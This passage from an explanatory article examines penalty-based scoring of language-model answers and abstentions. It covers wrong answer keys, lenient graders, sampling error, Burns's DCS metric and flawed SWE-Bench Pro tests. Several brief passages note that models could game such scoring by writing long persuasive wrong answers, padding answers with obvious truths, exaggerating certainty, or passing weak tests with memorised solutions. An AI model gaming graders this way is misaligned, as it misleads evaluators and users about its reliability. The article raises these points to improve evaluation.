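On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the calibrated P(True) filter and got fewer of them wrong in all three runs. It also trained faster, taking about 1.9 hours for three runs, while twelve runs of reinforcement learning took 23.7 hours. Tying the penalty to the stated threshold seemed to help the reinforcement learning, but results varied so much between runs that the difference could be chance. The models trained with reinforcement learning hardly followed the threshold, whether or not their training penalty had depended on it. Their coverage fell by only 2 percentage points as the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85.

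This is a rather unfavourable test of reinforcement learning. Terven and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation, as RLEC does, but they used the $b=1$ rewards throughout, and He and colleagues found that the thresholds became hard to distinguish at that setting. With those rewards, a correct answer is worth 1 point more than a wrong one at every threshold. If all eight sampled replies are answers, changing the threshold shifts every reward equally, and subtracting the average cancels the shift. The reinforcement learning also used 504 questions, while the selector learned from 2,000.

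When the penalty is known in advance, training the model on it is the better-supported option. Mohamadi and colleagues report that, on MATH, their fixed-penalty models matched a model trained like RLCR when errors carried no penalty and outperformed it when they did, most clearly at high penalties. If each user chooses a threshold, a cut-off applied outside the model has the advantage that raising $t$ can never lead to more answers, however the prompt is worded. RLEC may offer the same control without the extra step, but the evidence comes from one team.

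An outside cut-off still works only as well as the estimates it relies on. Terven and colleagues calibrated their selector on TriviaQA and then applied it unchanged to NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google. The selector ranked right answers above wrong ones much better than the original model's P(True) did, but it still scored below a system that declines every question.

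## What can distort a threshold score

Many of the models described so far scored below the always-abstain baseline. Overconfidence is the natural explanation, but measurement error can also contribute. Answer keys contain mistakes, graders misjudge replies, and chance affects every average. A heavy penalty of $L$ points per wrong answer magnifies all three, because marking one correct answer as wrong lowers the total by $1+L$ points instead of 1.

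### Wrong answer keys

Suppose errors in the key cause a grader to reject a share $e$ of right answers. A perfect model that answers every question then averages

$$(1-e) - eL = 1 - e(1+L) = 1 - \frac{e}{1-t} .$$

If 10% of the answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will average zero at a threshold of 0.9, the same as a model that declines every question. Scored by ordinary accuracy against the same key, it would still get 0.9.

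| Share of wrong keys | Perfect model, $t=0.5$ | Perfect model, $t=0.75$ | Perfect model, $t=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 6.5% | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −2.00 |

Error rates like these occur in well-known benchmarks. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors. Of the virology questions it examined, 57% had an error of some kind and about 30% had a wrong key. The 6.49% includes unclear questions as well as wrong keys, so the second row of the table is a worst case for MMLU as a whole.

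The kind of fault in a benchmark's questions or answer keys matters more under a threshold rule than under accuracy. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, rechecked parts of fifteen older benchmarks. Among 300 school maths problems from SVAMP, they corrected three answer keys and removed 27 questions that made no sense or had several reasonable answers. One wrong key gave 2 as the number of bags of cookies, although the question said there were 14. At a threshold of 0.9, a perfect model that answered all 300 problems could average as little as zero if the key rejected its answers to all 30 faulty ones. If it declined the 27 bad questions and was marked wrong only on the three with wrong keys, it would average 0.81. Abstaining is a good response to a nonsensical question, but it doesn't protect a model from a wrong key, because the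 model has good reason to be confident in its answer.

A model that has memorised the answer key is protected from errors in it. "Are We Done with MMLU?" found that models sometimes gave the official answer to faulty questions, which may mean they saw those questions in training. At a threshold of 0.9, a model that repeats a wrong official answer scores 10 points more on that question than one that gives the true answer.

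Benchmark designers can also accidentally raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys by keeping only hard questions. Suppose 3% of candidate questions have wrong keys, and an earlier model answers 70% of the sound ones correctly. If the designers keep only the questions on which this model is marked wrong, they keep 30% of the sound questions and all those with wrong keys. The share with wrong keys rises to $0.03/(0.03 + 0.97 \times 0.3)$, or about 9%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports this effect in image benchmarks. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience both filtered out easy questions, so their makers had particular reason to check the keys.

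Expert-written questions can also contain errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the home page of a set of very hard maths problems, carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A month later, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026).

The best remedy is to recheck the questions. Vendrow and colleagues gave each one to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. This takes much less work than inspecting everything, but it misses a wrong key if every model's answer matches it, as might happen with memorised answers. Some errors will remain, so an evaluator should also keep the threshold well below $1-e$. For example, if 1% of the keys are wrong, a perfect model averages zero at a threshold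 of 0.99.

### Lenient graders

A grader can also accept answers that are wrong. If it accepts a share $f$ of them, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns the point with probability $p + f(1-p)$. Answering is worthwhile when this exceeds $t$, so the real threshold is

$$\frac{t-f}{1-f} .$$

If the grader also rejects a share $e$ of right answers, because of a bad key or excessive strictness, the real threshold becomes $(t-f)/(1-e-f)$.

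| Intended threshold | Accepts 10% of wrong answers | Rejects 10% of right answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Leniency therefore has its largest effect on low thresholds, and wrong keys on high ones. Leniency can still inflate scores where it hardly moves the threshold, and it inflates them more for models that give more wrong answers. With a penalty of 9 points, each wrong answer marked correct adds 10 points to the score. If the grader accepts 5% of wrong answers, a model that makes 40 errors per 100 questions gains 20 points on average, while a model that makes 10 gains only 5.

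The *Nature* article notes that language-model graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics. Kalai and colleagues warn that this can encourage hallucination. A developer who trains a model on such a grader's scores may end up teaching it to write long, persuasive answers.

An evaluator can estimate both error rates by having people mark a sample of replies, but a large penalty requires a large sample. In the hand check of SimpleQA's grader, people disagreed with only 2 of 300 grades, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 2.4%. With a penalty of 9 points, that rate could move a model's average by 0.24.

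### Luck and sample size

Even perfect marking leaves chance variation. If a model is right on a share $a$ of the questions it answers, the standard deviation of its score on one answered question is

$$(1+L)\sqrt{a(1-a)} .$$

At 90% accuracy, the standard deviation of the score per answered question is 0.3 points with no penalty and 3 points with a penalty of 9. Over 900 answered questions, the standard error of the average is 0.01 points without the penalty and 0.1 with it.

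Converting to the credit scale multiplies the standard deviation by $1-t$, which brings it back to 0.3, but it also shrinks every lead by the same factor. An evaluator therefore needs the same number of questions on either scale.

The higher the threshold, the more questions a test needs to show that a model scores better than always abstaining. If a model answers every question and its accuracy is halfway between the threshold $t$ and 100%, its gain over always abstaining equals two standard errors on a test of $8/(1-t) - 4$ questions.

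| Threshold | Model's accuracy | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 12 |
| 0.75 | 87.5% | 28 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 76 |
| 0.99 | 99.5% | 796 |

A model that answers only a fifth of the questions needs a test roughly five times as long, because its accuracy can be measured only on the questions it answers. Telling two good models apart also takes far more questions than telling one of them apart from the baseline.

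It helps to give both models the same questions and compare them question by question. For the SimpleQA experiment, Kalai and colleagues used a paired permutation test. It takes the difference between two methods' scores on each question and flips the signs of these differences at random, 200,000 times in their case. If random flipping almost never produces an average difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. (This deals with luck only. More questions don't correct a biased key.)

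### Choosing a threshold

No single threshold suits every use. Someone trying to remember a film's title wants guesses, unlike a pharmacist checking a dose. Kalai and colleagues consider the net score's threshold of 0.5 arguably better than the usual 0, but not appropriate everywhere.

The choice of score can also change which model ranks first. On an earlier version of the AA-Omniscience leaderboard by Jackson and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, but GPT-6 Astra led on net score, 44 to 43. That one-point lead is also fragile because of sampling error. Claude Fable 5.1's figures imply about 24% wrong answers, which gives its net score a standard error of about 1.1 points on 6,000 questions and 1.6 on 3,000.

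An evaluator can avoid choosing a single threshold by publishing a curve of scores over many thresholds. For a closed rubric, this requires no extra runs. If a model gets a share $A$ of all questions right and declines a share $B$, its credit-scale score at threshold $t$ is $A + Bt$, so anyone who knows the two shares can calculate the score at any threshold. For an open rubric, the evaluator has to rerun the test at each threshold, because the model may change its answers.

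Averaging the curve into one number loses much of this information. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, and another gets 35 right and 15 wrong and declines 50. Both average 0.60 on the credit scale across all thresholds from 0 to 1, above the 0.50 for always abstaining. But the first model leads by 0.60 to 0.35 at a threshold of 0 and trails by 0.60 to 0.80 at 0.9. The average also doesn't show that both models score lower than one that declines every question at any threshold above 0.7.

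### Partial, hedged and long answers

Threshold rules are easiest to apply to short factual questions, but even these can have partly correct answers. Suppose a model is asked when a bridge opened, and it assigns 40% probability to its best guess at the year and 90% to the decade. If only the exact year counts as correct, and a correct answer gains one point, an error loses one and abstaining scores zero, giving the year averages −0.2 points. The model should therefore abstain, and the user doesn't learn even the decade. If the evaluator gives half a point for the right decade, naming it averages $0.9 \times 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.35$ points. Partial credit can therefore encourage a vaguer but useful answer, but the evaluator has to decide how much credit such an answer should get.

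Hedged replies raise a similar problem, and Moon's results showed how much can depend on which replies count as abstentions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues add a case in which the grader lacks information. A user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. The reply may be accurate but useless to that user. Asking which kind of phone the user means would be better, but a grader with only three categories would probably record the question as an abstention.

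Long answers contain many claims, and the preprint's simplest definition counts a reply as an error if any of them is false. Suppose a short biography contains 20 claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being true. All 20 are true only about 67% of the time, so at a threshold of 0.75 the model should refuse to write the biography. Kalai and colleagues suggest that counting the errors would be natural. Scoring each claim separately makes the biography worth writing, but it also lets a model pad its answer with obvious truths to make up for its errors. A grader could limit this by giving points only for facts on a list prepared in advance.

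The pass-or-fail tests used to mark code can reject good solutions, as a wrong answer key does, or accept bad ones, as a lenient grader does. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended replacing that benchmark with a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. The company withdrew its endorsement, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports.

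*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* quotes a comment describing a separate audit, in which a programmer judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Some tests required the exact class names that the original developers had chosen, which the task never mentioned. With a penalty of 3 points per failed task, a perfect programmer who attempted every task would average between 0.40 and 0.04 points per task. With a penalty of 9, the average would be between −0.5 and −1.4. Abstaining wouldn't help much, because the programmer can't see the tests and so can't tell which tasks are unfair.

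Some tests also check too little. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that OpenAI's human reviewers found this fault in 9.4% of tasks and its AI agents found it in 4.1%. The best models' pass rate had risen to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks were broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through weak tests, lucky choices or memorised solutions. Adding a penalty to this benchmark would mostly amplify its faults, so evaluators should repair the tests first.

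### Burns's Distributional Correctness Score

A threshold score uses only the model's final decision. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, tries to score everything the model believes about a multiple-choice question. The evaluator adds "I don't know" to the options and reads off the probability the model gives to each. If $p_c$ is the probability on the correct answer, $P_W$ the total on the wrong ones and $p_{\text{idk}}$ the probability on "I don't know", the Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) is

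$$(l_c\,p_c - l_w P_W)(1 - p_{\text{idk}}) .$$

The weights $l_c$ and $l_w$ are normally both 1, so the score runs from −1 to 1 and complete abstention scores 0.

Burns compares two models that both put 40% on the right answer. One puts 59% on wrong answers and 1% on "I don't know", and scores −0.19. The other puts 21% on wrong answers and 39% on "I don't know", and scores 0.12. Both have the same accuracy, although the second puts much less weight on wrong answers.

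For a model that must either commit fully to an answer or abstain, the threshold is $l_w/(l_c + l_w)$. With $l_c = 1$, $l_w$ is simply the error penalty $L$. (Burns's definition requires $l_c$ to be at least as large as $l_w$, which would rule out thresholds above 0.5, but one of his own examples uses weights of 1 and 3 for a threshold of 0.75.)

Burns tested six small open models on 12 benchmarks. The highest score was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where its accuracy was 68%. On six of the benchmarks every model scored below zero, which he takes as a sign of a strong tendency to hallucinate. The number of answer options explains part of these negative scores. A model that assigns equal probability to every option scores 0 with two options, −0.5 with four and −0.8 with ten. The six benchmarks generally offer four or more options, while most results on two-option tests such as PIQA and Winogrande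 are close to zero.

A more serious problem is that DCS rewards exaggeration. Suppose a model is torn between two answers, with 60% on one and 40% on the other. If it reports those figures, it expects $0.6 \times 0.2 - 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.04$ points. If it claims to be certain of its favourite, it expects $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. This holds generally. For a given probability $z$ on "I don't know", a model does best to put all the rest on its favourite answer. If that answer has a chance $q$ of being right, and $l_c = 1$ and $l_w = L$, the expected score is

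$$(1-z)^2\,\bigl[\,q - L(1-q)\,\bigr] .$$

The expression in brackets is the expected score of an answer under the ordinary penalty rule. If it is positive, the best $z$ is 0, and if it is negative, the best $z$ is 1. A model trained to maximise DCS would therefore report complete certainty or complete ignorance, and its probabilities would give no more information than a decision to answer or abstain.

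Burns acknowledges that DCS isn't a proper scoring rule and says this is deliberate. He argues that the questions, unlike tomorrow's weather, have definite answers, so asking for calibrated probabilities makes no sense. This isn't convincing, because a model can be uncertain about a settled fact, and users benefit from knowing how uncertain it is. DCS may still be useful for describing models that haven't been trained on it.

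It also requires more access to the model than a threshold score, which needs only the reply. Burns computed the probability of every option from each model's internal outputs, which many commercial chatbots don't provide. Free-text questions also have no fixed list of options.

### Users' preferences and the cost of caution

In September 2025, Wei Xing raised two practical objections to the preprint's remedy in The Conversation: users dislike a chatbot that often says "I don't know", and estimating confidence takes extra computation.

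IBM Think quotes Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, as saying that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything is not very useful, and that better evaluations should help developers decide where a model belongs between always answering and never answering. A threshold score already discourages excessive caution, because a model that declines a question when its chance $p$ of being right is above the threshold $t$ forgoes $(p-t)/(1-t)$ points on average. If users would rather have an answer that is 30% likely to be right than no answer, that is a reason to set the threshold below 0.3, but not to ignore errors.

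How often a model should abstain also depends on how hard the questions are. Under Hellman and Raviv's limit, a model that would get 5% of everyday questions wrong should decline at most 10% of them at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.9 the limit rises to 50%, which most users would surely find intolerable in an ordinary chatbot. Xing's objection is therefore strong against high thresholds for general use and weak against moderate ones. The scoring rule also can't remove the commercial risk that arises because users notice every refusal but may never notice a false answer.

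Penalising errors adds no computation to a benchmark, because the evaluator only scores the same replies differently. Testing at four stated thresholds means running the benchmark four times. For deployed models, the consistency check in the *Nature* article requires a second answer and a judgement for every question. The whole experiment cost $2,778.56 for about 173,000 answers from the four large models, or roughly 1.6 cents per answer, including judging and grading.

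At these prices, the check adds perhaps 2 cents to a question. With ordinary prompts, it removed about 30 of GPT-5's wrong answers per 100 SimpleQA questions, at about 7 cents per wrong answer, though it also removed about seven correct answers. On easier questions, where it might prevent one error in 100, preventing that error would cost about $2, which is cheap for a legal or medical question but expensive for a free chatbot. Other methods cost less. Putting the rule in the prompt requires no second answer, and training a model to abstain moves most of the expense from everyday use to development.

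### When users state no threshold

Open-rubric scores don't measure how a model behaves when the prompt gives no threshold, and most users never give one. A developer who looked only at those scores would have no reason to prefer a model that is cautious by default over one that guesses freely.

Changed benchmarks could still affect ordinary conversations in two ways. A developer might adopt a method such as the consistency check because it improves benchmark scores, then leave it on for all users. Or a company that runs a chatbot could set a threshold in the system message, perhaps 0.9 for a medical service and 0 for a trivia game. The second way would work only if models followed a threshold placed far from the question and surrounded by other instructions. Moon's experiments give some reason to doubt that they would, because adding one harmless sentence could change most of a model's decisions.

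Training could target default behaviour more directly, but developers would have to choose the stage carefully. They could penalise "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction during pretraining. Santosh Vempala, one of the researchers behind the preprint, told IBM Think that this might have undesirable side effects, since nobody fully understands why ordinary next-word prediction works so well. Penalties in later training avoid that risk. In Moon's fine-tuning, though, the examples without a rule always called for an answer, so the model practised guessing on the kind of prompt most users write.

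An evaluator who wants to change a model's default behaviour therefore needs some closed-rubric questions that penalise wrong answers, even though the threshold is arbitrary. These questions should look like ordinary requests and come from the model's intended use, so that the penalty can reflect the harm an error would do there. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that selects or trains one version of a model on open-rubric scores and another on accuracy, then compares how often each invents facts in conversations that mention no scoring rule.
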